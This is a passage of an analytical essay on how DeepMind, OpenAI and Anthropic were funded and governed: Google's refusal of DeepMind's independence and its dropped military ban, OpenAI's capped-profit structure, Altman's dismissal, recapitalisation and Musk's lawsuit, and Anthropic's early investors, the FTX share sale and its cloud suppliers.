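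The deal never closed. Mallaby told Axios that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go. In late April 2021, Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort was over. The Wall Street Journal reported this the following month, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces part of its article. The newspaper's sources said that Google had called off the talks, and that the founders had sought a legal structure used by non-profit groups because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The article supports Mallaby's account on the main points and appeared five years before his book.

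Hassabis also told the staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Under the founders' earlier plan, Alphabet would have had a third of the seats.

### What each side could threaten

Google's strongest advantage was that it owned DeepMind's programs, patents and computers, which the founders would have had to leave behind if they quit. The Review Agreement might have stopped Google from taking control of an AGI, but it gave the founders no right to take their existing work to a new company.

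The terms on which staff had sold their shares also favoured Google. Under an arrangement called an earn-out, DeepMind's founders and early employees had to stay for some years to receive their full proceeds from the sale. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at about £100 million and reported, citing a source close to the company, that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' earn-outs by two years. Anyone who left early to join an independent DeepMind might have given up a great deal of money. Google could also wait, because it kept DeepMind for as long as the talks went on.

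The founders' main threat was to leave and take the researchers with them. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. If those employees left, they might join Facebook or Apple, so Google had good reason to keep Hassabis happy. Good publicity also strengthened his position. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and such successes were valuable to a parent company facing criticism over privacy and fake news.

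But researchers cannot do much without money and computers. Hoffman's pledge made the threat to leave more believable, though a fifth of the target was not enough to carry it out. The founders' own beliefs weakened the threat further, because anyone who thought that other labs might soon build AGI would have been reluctant to spend several years rebuilding what he already had at Google.

In November 2018, while DeepMind was still seeking independence, Google took over part of it. DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led, had signed agreements with four large hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service for Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Google announced its own health division on 8 November. Five days later, it emerged that DeepMind Health would join that division, a change for which the hospitals got three days' notice.

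Suleyman had promised in 2016 that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The takeover therefore did not in itself break the promise, but keeping it now depended on Google.

DeepMind Health also had an Independent Review Panel. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. According to several people familiar with the event, he had asked Suleyman to give the panel the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak publicly about what they found. If Bracken's side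 is right, Suleyman refused his own overseers the kind of formal power he and Hassabis were then demanding from Google.

### The end of the ban on military use

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google needed DeepMind for its products. In April 2023 it merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress, as Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. Hassabis, who had failed to get DeepMind out of Google, took charge of nearly all of Google's AI research as head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.

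After the merger, Google had much more to lose by keeping the military condition of 2014. When DeepMind was a separate lab working on Go, Google gave up little by keeping the lab's work away from armies. A ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology would now have covered Gemini, which Google wanted to sell to governments as well as other customers.

In 2018 Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Google withdrew from the project, and Pichai published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons and other technology designed or used mainly to injure people or directly help injure them, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. They also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. That year DeepMind and its founders signed a pledge not to take part in or support the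 development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed both exclusions from its principles. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post that did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Hassabis wrote the post with James Manyika, a senior vice-president. In Google's *Responsible AI*, they argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

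The new principles replaced the list of forbidden uses with a case-by-case test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks. Google would also stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and consider whether a customer needed specially developed technology or could use what was already widely available. Employees could call a weapons contract a violation of the old list, but under the new test Google decides what counts as a benefit and how heavily to weigh it.

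The test does sometimes lead Google to refuse. In February 2026 the company dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner (2026), a former DeepMind research scientist, describes the episode in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, his account of trying to stop a much broader military contract.

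That contract, which Google signed in April, lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Department of War named Google on 1 May among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks.

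Google was under pressure at the time. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for compromised foreign firms. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, had already speculated that Google changed its principles in 2025 out of fear of the Trump administration, though he said he had no inside information.

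Hassabis had defended that change in an interview soon after he announced it, before Google signed the Pentagon contract. The interviewer reminded him that Google had agreed in 2014 not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis did not dispute that the agreement had existed, but said that the world had become more dangerous and that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the central idea had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. Turner rightly objects that Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the bans. Google may always have weighed benefits against harms, but in 2018 it had also named uses that it would refuse whatever the benefits.

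The public cannot tell whether Google broke the original condition or the two sides agreed to change it when they reorganised, because neither side published the contract.

The Pentagon contract caused lasting trouble with staff. More than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified work, and in May DeepMind's workers in Britain voted to unionise over military contracts, according to Fortune. In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the contracts, Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The founders had once used the risk of losing researchers to win concessions from Google, but that risk did not stop Google from signing the Pentagon contract.

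### Structures or trust

Hassabis has since changed his mind about the founders' goal, a change he described as growing up. He told Mallaby that they had wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good intentions, but that this had proved very difficult. He argued that a governance board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis, and that a safety charter, written years in advance, would probably set the wrong limits. He had therefore focused on earning the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be included in decisions about safety when they arose.

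Mallaby partly agrees with Hassabis, and DeepMind's history gives Hassabis's view some support. The oversight board met once and then disappeared. The Review Agreement applied to AGI, while the dispute that led researchers to resign concerned a product that Google was already selling. But the founders set the right limit on military use 12 years before it mattered, and that limit still did not survive.

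Turner interprets this history differently. He points out that Hassabis lost faith in formal structures only after Pichai had refused him one. Turner thinks a person involved in the company's decisions faces the same crisis as a board, but with less transparency and more to lose, because he owns stock in the company and has friends there. Hassabis was involved in the Pentagon contract, which contained no binding limits.

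Turner drafted a plan for a review body of seven senior staff, who would advise on military contracts. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but any such decision would have to be disclosed in an annual report to the company's AI staff. He sent the plan to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. They had not done so when Google signed with the Pentagon. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms anyway, and that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

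Turner has the better explanation of why DeepMind's protections failed. Project Mario needed Google's agreement, which Google withheld. The AI principles belonged to Google, which could rewrite them at any time. DeepMind never had a working board with the legal power to overrule Google, so its history is weak evidence about whether such a board would do the right thing in a crisis, and Hassabis could still be right about that.

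Hassabis wanted independence from Google, but he did not always seek outside checks. Around 2019, OpenAI's leaders proposed that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together, according to four people familiar with the offer. The aim was to keep either lab from cutting corners on safety, but Hassabis preferred to go on alone.

By July 2026 he was asking for a check from outside the industry, in the form of a US standards body for the most advanced models. It would be similar to FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision, and could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. A company could therefore refuse, which was also the weakness of DeepMind's earlier arrangements.

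The following month, on 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, saying he wanted time to focus on the big picture as AGI came close. His move left DeepMind without a founder running it from day to day for the first time since 2010. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) describes a lab already shaken by delayed models, senior departures and the fight over defence contracts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He told staff they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

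## OpenAI: donors, a dispute over control and a change of structure

Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher from Google, founded OpenAI in December 2015 so that someone other than Google would develop AGI. They tried to protect its purpose from the start by making it a non-profit with no shares for anyone to buy, whereas DeepMind's founders had sold their company and then tried to protect its purpose by contract.

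The founders agreed that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit, that it would not exist for anyone's private gain, and that safety should be "a first-class requirement". These facts come from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling that sent Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI to trial. Altman also planned a bylaw requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk, who became co-chair with Altman, had doubts about the legal form. A month before the launch, he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

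### Pledges and gifts

Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless", suggested $1 billion, and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". OpenAI announced $1 billion. After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, in total roughly a seventh of the announced sum. Taken literally, Musk's promise would have required him to give about $900 million.

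The court put Musk's gifts at about $38 million, of which $12.7 million was rent for OpenAI's offices. The rest came in about five quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. In November 2017 he complained to Brockman that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had given nothing. If his percentage was right, the other donors had given only about $12 million by then, and most of their $90 million came after he stopped his quarterly payments.

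A gift suited the donors' stated aims because a lab that owed nobody a return could publish its research and had no reason to sell itself to Google. The nonprofit form also helped with recruitment and reputation, and Brockman later called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". American donors can also usually deduct gifts to charity from their taxable income.

In exchange, the donors gave up the profits and votes that shares could have brought them. Musk gave mostly through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The funds' managers warned him that he would no longer control the assets. His influence came from his board seat and from the money he had not yet given. A donor who attaches a specific purpose to a gift may be able to enforce it in court, but whether Musk had attached one was still in dispute ten years later.

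### The dispute over control, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 OpenAI's researchers found that a program they were training to play the video game Dota 2 kept improving as they gave it more computing power. Sutskever wrote to Musk in July that the lab should go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. That would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI (2024) published this email and many of those quoted below as part of its defence against Musk, so it chose which ones the public saw.

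OpenAI has since said it realised in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. The emails from that summer support a smaller claim, that it would need billions in total and tens of millions in the short run. In November Brockman put the upper limit for 2018 at $150 million, which was more than the non-profit raised from donors in its whole history, and noted that more money would not make the lab move faster.

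By July Musk and his co-founders had agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and they spent six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own 50 to 60 percent of it. In September he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

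Musk's plan for the board gave him four seats and the other three founders one each. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, when his four seats would be a third or a quarter of the total. But nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk's four directors could therefore have kept his majority for as long as he liked by blocking new members.

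On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told Musk in an email that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much it mattered to him. He feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and they said it made no sense to respond with a company in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same email they asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motive. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from objecting sooner. Brockman's interest in money also appears in his private notes from that month, where he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

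Musk replied within minutes that the discussions were over. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for their startup. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Reid Hoffman, who had pledged $1 billion to the plan for an independent DeepMind, covered OpenAI's salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money.

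Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, with an immediate budget of $1 billion and much more later. He endorsed an email suggesting that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". The move would have solved the lab's money problem, but it would also have put the lab under Musk's control and given it a duty to Tesla's shareholders. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla.

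The remaining founders then looked for other money. In January 2018 they considered selling a digital currency to raise $10 billion, an idea that Musk first supported and then rejected, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Brockman also told Musk that he had spoken with wealthy people who believed AGI might arrive within ten years, and that they had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite" for investing.

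Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018, saying that he would pursue AGI at Tesla. He kept paying the rent until September 2020, a little under $10 million in all. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering compared with Google at zero and wrote that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. Like DeepMind in 2013, OpenAI could have survived on the money it had, but its leaders did not think that was enough to keep up with Google.

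### The capped-profit company

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit's board. Investors and employees could share in its profits up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the non-profit. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

Each investment had its own cap. The court's ruling gives the terms for Microsoft, the largest investor.

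| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

If Microsoft's first investment had earned a $30 billion share of the profits, Microsoft would have kept $20 billion and given up the rest. This 20-fold cap is generous for a successful startup investment. Founders Fund made at most 16 times its money on DeepMind, so the same cap would not have reduced its return.

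OpenAI set the caps at more than $250 billion in total, and investors and staff had to receive all of that before the non-profit received anything. With a cap of $250 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing from profits of $200 billion and $750 billion from profits of $1 trillion. The design would therefore make the non-profit rich only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, and its founders expected AGI to make it one.

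By 2023 the cap had become much weaker. After ten annual increases of 20 percent, Microsoft's $60 billion limit would have reached $372 billion, more than the minimum total OpenAI had given in 2019 for all the caps combined. An investment that grew by no more than 20 percent a year would never have reached its limit.

The board formally had more power than most investors would accept. According to messages from October 2022 that OpenAI later published, it could cancel all the equity if safety required it. But Microsoft, a strategic investor, obtained its influence by contract. The 2019 agreement made it OpenAI's only cloud supplier and gave it a year's exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could not release as open source during that time. OpenAI's leaders already had their own reasons for secrecy before the agreement. Sutskever had told Musk by email that OpenAI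 should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and Musk had replied "Yup".

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, saw Altman's commercial plans in March 2018, a year before his company invested, and wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its leaders could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Musk knew at least part of the plan. Altman sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement the following March. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it, and he later declined offers of equity. But the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer of nearly all the non-profit's assets.

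### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Sutskever, a board member at the time, later testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception by Altman.

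Investors had no vote on the decision and no power to reverse it. Microsoft, which had by then committed $13 billion, learned of it shortly before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned.

DeepMind's founders had made a similar threat to Google, and it failed partly because they had nowhere to take their researchers. OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft, which already owned the computers that trained OpenAI's models and held licences to its technology. If they had left, the board would have kept its legal authority over OpenAI, but the company would have had almost no employees.

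Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive joined Microsoft in pressing for his return. A non-profit whose staff received salaries but no shares would not have faced this pressure.

The letter doesn't show how many people signed it for money, since they could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear for the company. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had created chaos and deceived senior colleagues. She still wanted him back because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

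Altman got his job back within five days. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Sutskever also left the board. The non-profit kept the right to dismiss the chief executive, but any later board would know that directors had lost their seats after using it.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

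Altman had wanted to loosen the non-profit's control well before the board dismissed him. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, he sent Microsoft plans for a new structure. One aim was to end the non-profit's formal control and so reduce "private benefit risk", the danger that a charity breaks the law by serving private interests.

In December 2024 the board was considering turning OpenAI into a more conventional company with a non-profit beside it (Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*). Musk tried to stop this by bidding about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. He offered to withdraw the bid if Altman gave up the conversion (Botros, 2025, *Elon Musk says he’ll withdraw his $97 billion bid for control*). The board refused, but the bid probably still had some effect, because directors who gave up control for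 much less would have had to explain why. Within days they were considering special voting rights for the non-profit to keep out hostile buyers (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*).

OpenAI changed its restructuring plan in 2025 and kept the non-profit in control. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) described the plan it disclosed in September 2025 as substantially different from the one Musk had asked the judge to block. OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed to it. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the non-profit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

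Microsoft received 27 percent of the new company and the Foundation about 26 percent, which left a little under half for employees and other investors. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

The restructuring removed the caps. The Foundation had been entitled to all profits above them, and it now owned about 26 percent of the company. Using the simplified figure of $250 billion for the caps, the two arrangements are worth the same to the non-profit if total profits come to about $338 billion, because 26 percent of that and the excess over $250 billion are both about $88 billion. If profits are lower, the non-profit receives more under the new arrangement. If they reached $1 trillion, it would receive $260 billion instead of $750 billion.

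This comparison makes the old structure look somewhat better than it was, because later investments had added new caps and Microsoft's was rising every year. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if their price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. And investors might have refused to keep funding a lab whose profits were capped. Still, the non-profit gave up the most in the case its founders had created it for, where AGI makes its owner extraordinarily rich.

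The OpenAI Foundation's powers no longer depend on how much of OpenAI Group it owns. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Under agreements with two state attorneys general, directors deciding questions of safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These terms are stronger than anything DeepMind obtained from Google, because the attorneys general can enforce them and OpenAI cannot change them on its own.

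Whether the Foundation would use these powers against the company is much less certain. When OpenAI completed the change, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have been overruling their own decisions. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

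### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024, dropped the case, and sued again in federal court that August. By the trial, he had two claims left against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. He alleged that they had broken a charitable trust by turning the lab he had funded into a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them break the trust.

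A donor creates a charitable trust by handing over property and showing an intention that the recipient use it for a particular charitable purpose. The recipient must then keep to that purpose, whereas a charity's directors have much more freedom in how they use an ordinary gift. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had strongly indicated she would be inclined to block the conversion if Musk's donations had created such a trust.

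OpenAI argued that a donor had no right to sue because enforcing charitable trusts is the attorney general's job. The judge disagreed in January 2026 and held that Musk could sue. She relied partly on an earlier California case, in which the court let a donor sue a university that had failed to appoint a qualified person to the heart surgery professorship the donor had paid for.

Musk's evidence of a condition on his funding began with a 2015 text message. When Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that they had to discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" non-profit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk's lawyers also showed that the founders had profited from the change of structure. Brockman's stake in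 OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Altman owned more than $1.65 billion of shares in companies that had signed large deals with it.

The evidence most awkward for OpenAI came from Brockman's private notes of November 2017. He wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]", and that turning it into a company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He also wrote that he could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they changed it three months later "then it was a lie".

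OpenAI published longer extracts and argued that they changed the meaning. Musk had just demanded that his co-founders commit to the non-profit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit its staff. On this reading, Brockman was explaining why they should refuse to make a promise they might not keep. The explanation is convincing for that sentence but less convincing for another in the same entry, where Brockman predicted that Musk would correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company.

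But the notes are better evidence of how the founders treated Musk in late 2017 than of a trust. A trust would have depended on what he and OpenAI agreed when he gave the money, and he had already made all his quarterly payments by late 2017. Only the rent he paid afterwards, less than $10 million, could have been a response to assurances from that autumn.

OpenAI's lawyers said that no document or witness showed any restriction on the gifts. They also pointed out that Musk himself proposed a for-profit company in 2017 and registered one. This weakens his claim to have cared about the legal form, though he could reply that he wanted the non-profit to survive alongside the company. According to notes from a September 2017 call, he said the non-profit "should still exist in some form", and it still exists today.

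The jury did not decide any of this. Musk had three years to sue, and he testified that he had understood what was happening only in late 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI replied that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment had been public since 2019. A public statement Musk wrote in September 2020, almost three and a half years before his first lawsuit, also counted against him. It said that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

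On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft. This removed a threat to OpenAI's existence as a business, since Musk had asked her to undo the recapitalisation, remove Altman and Brockman, and order payment of up to $134 billion to the non-profit.

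It left open whether his gifts had created a trust and whether OpenAI had broken it. The January ruling that a donor may sue does not bind other courts. The trial also did not examine whether the change of structure had made OpenAI's work less safe, because the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The date when the three years ran out was a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's factual findings.

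### Fundraising since the trial

In March 2026, before the trial, investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in a round that valued it at $852 billion. If that value included the new money, the round diluted the Foundation's 26 percent stake to about 22 percent, worth roughly $190 billion. OpenAI's lawyers put the stake at about $200 billion in court. The dilution did not reduce the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

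In June, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI confirmed that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. By September it had postponed the listing and was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026).

Investors offered OpenAI less than it had hoped. On 1 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had reduced its fundraising target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that about $11 billion had arrived by early November. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares. It expects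 revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, but the whole $20 billion would cover only six months of the cash it expects to burn that year.

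## Anthropic: investors worried about AI risk, and the stock market listing of 2026

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation that could sell shares, so they never faced OpenAI's problem of turning a charity into something investors could own. But they needed shareholders who would accept a company that might put safety before profit, and they found the first of them among rich people who already feared AI.

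### The first two rounds

In early 2021 Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn, among other potential investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). That May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a series A round led by Tallinn. The other investors it named were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; James McClave; and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement did not give individual amounts or voting terms.

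Moskovitz had given money to OpenAI in its early years and fallen out with its leaders as it became more commercial. At Anthropic he became a non-voting board observer, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). He is also the largest funder of AI safety non-profits.

The second round, in April 2022, raised $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led it and supplied about $500 million, four times the total raised in the first round. Two other investors, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, were executives in his companies. Tallinn also invested.

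Amodei later told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried seemed to care about safety, but that there were enough warning signs to give him only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Anthropic therefore got most of its money from Bankman-Fried without letting him direct the company. Musk had demanded a majority of OpenAI's board in 2017, when he had given it much less than Bankman-Fried gave Anthropic.

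### Tallinn's reasons, and the case against them

Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic, which trains frontier models, but in December 2026 he told the BBC that the training of more powerful AI "needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He called for a moratorium on frontier models and warned that humanity could die out within a few years if governments did not regulate AI (International Business Times, 2026, *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'*).

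He had told Steve Hsu that he invests to gain a voice and displace less careful investors, and that he keeps his stakes small to avoid speeding up the labs. That account doesn't fit Anthropic's first round well, because he led the round and so probably helped the company more than the size of his cheque suggests.

He displaced other investors only if Amodei could have raised the $124 million without him. Otherwise he helped create another competitor in the race he wanted to slow. He may well have helped create one, because in 2021 Anthropic had no product and ChatGPT's release was more than a year away.

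Anthropic spent more than $124 million a week on computing in 2025. By then the company had many willing investors, and one more or less would have made little difference to its speed. Tallinn's argument about displacement is therefore most convincing for the later rounds, in which a small investor had almost no influence. In the first round he could have had more influence, but his money was also more likely to affect whether the lab got started.

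Defenders of the investment can reply that the founders had already left OpenAI and would probably have found money elsewhere, perhaps from a company that wanted a product quickly. They might also say that the world is better off if at least one leading lab takes the danger seriously. Critics can object that a new lab at the frontier gives the other labs a reason to hurry, however careful its founders are.

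Moskovitz has come close to conceding the objection. "Cari [Tuna, his wife] and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the Times when the company went public, adding that Anthropic and the other leading labs should slow down. His disappointment suggests that his board seat gave him little control over the company's pace, but it does not show that the race would have been slower without Anthropic.

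The investment made Tallinn a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz. His call for a moratorium is more credible because one could cost him a lot of money. Moskovitz no longer had his own money at stake, because in early 2025 he and Tuna had moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

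### The sale of FTX's shares

FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars, and Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud. The managers who took over the bankrupt company had to sell its assets to repay its creditors, and they were not required to consider buyers' views on AI safety.

They sold the Anthropic shares, by then roughly 8 percent of the company, in two rounds in 2024. The first round covered about two thirds of the stake and raised $884 million. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from a marketplace for private shares, mistakenly gives that figure as the price of the whole stake. According to bankruptcy court filings, a company belonging to Mubadala, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, was the largest buyer in that round, paying about $500 million. The trading firm Jane Street and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares.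 The estate sold the rest a few months later for about $452 million, to buyers including the venture firm G Squared.

FTX's creditors received about $1.34 billion for an investment of $500 million, or 2.7 times the cost in two years. If the estate had kept the stake, it would have been worth more than $30 billion at the price of the 2026 listing, even if later rounds had diluted it from 8 percent to 3 percent. But people who had lost their savings wanted their money back, and an estate cannot risk that money for years on a company that sells shares only privately.

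Bankman-Fried had talked about protecting humanity from AI, but his stake in Anthropic passed to a Gulf state and to professional investors, who presumably wanted returns. The shares carried no votes, so the sale changed who would profit from Anthropic but had little effect on who ran it. If Bankman-Fried had obtained the kind of control that Musk sought at OpenAI, FTX's creditors might have been able to auction that control as well.

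### From patrons to suppliers

FTX's bankruptcy also removed the one patron who had shown he would pay for Anthropic's growth. Google filled part of the gap with an investment of about $300 million that became public in February 2023. That September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, eight times what FTX had paid. According to Augment, Amazon's commitments have since grown to as much as $33 billion, some of which depends on milestones.

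Few billionaires could have kept up with this. Amazon and Google also stood to gain in a way that Tallinn and Moskovitz did not, because Anthropic would spend much of the money on their chips and cloud services. As suppliers, the two companies earn more when Anthropic trains larger models, whatever happens to its shares, so they have a commercial reason to want the growth that the first investors now want to slow.

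Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4 percent, according to the final prospectus cited in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). None of these shares carries a vote on general matters. The suppliers' influence comes from contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which equipment deliveries unlock payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

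Broadcom shows how closely the roles overlap. It supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November 2026. If Anthropic stopped growing, Broadcom could lose in all three roles at once.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

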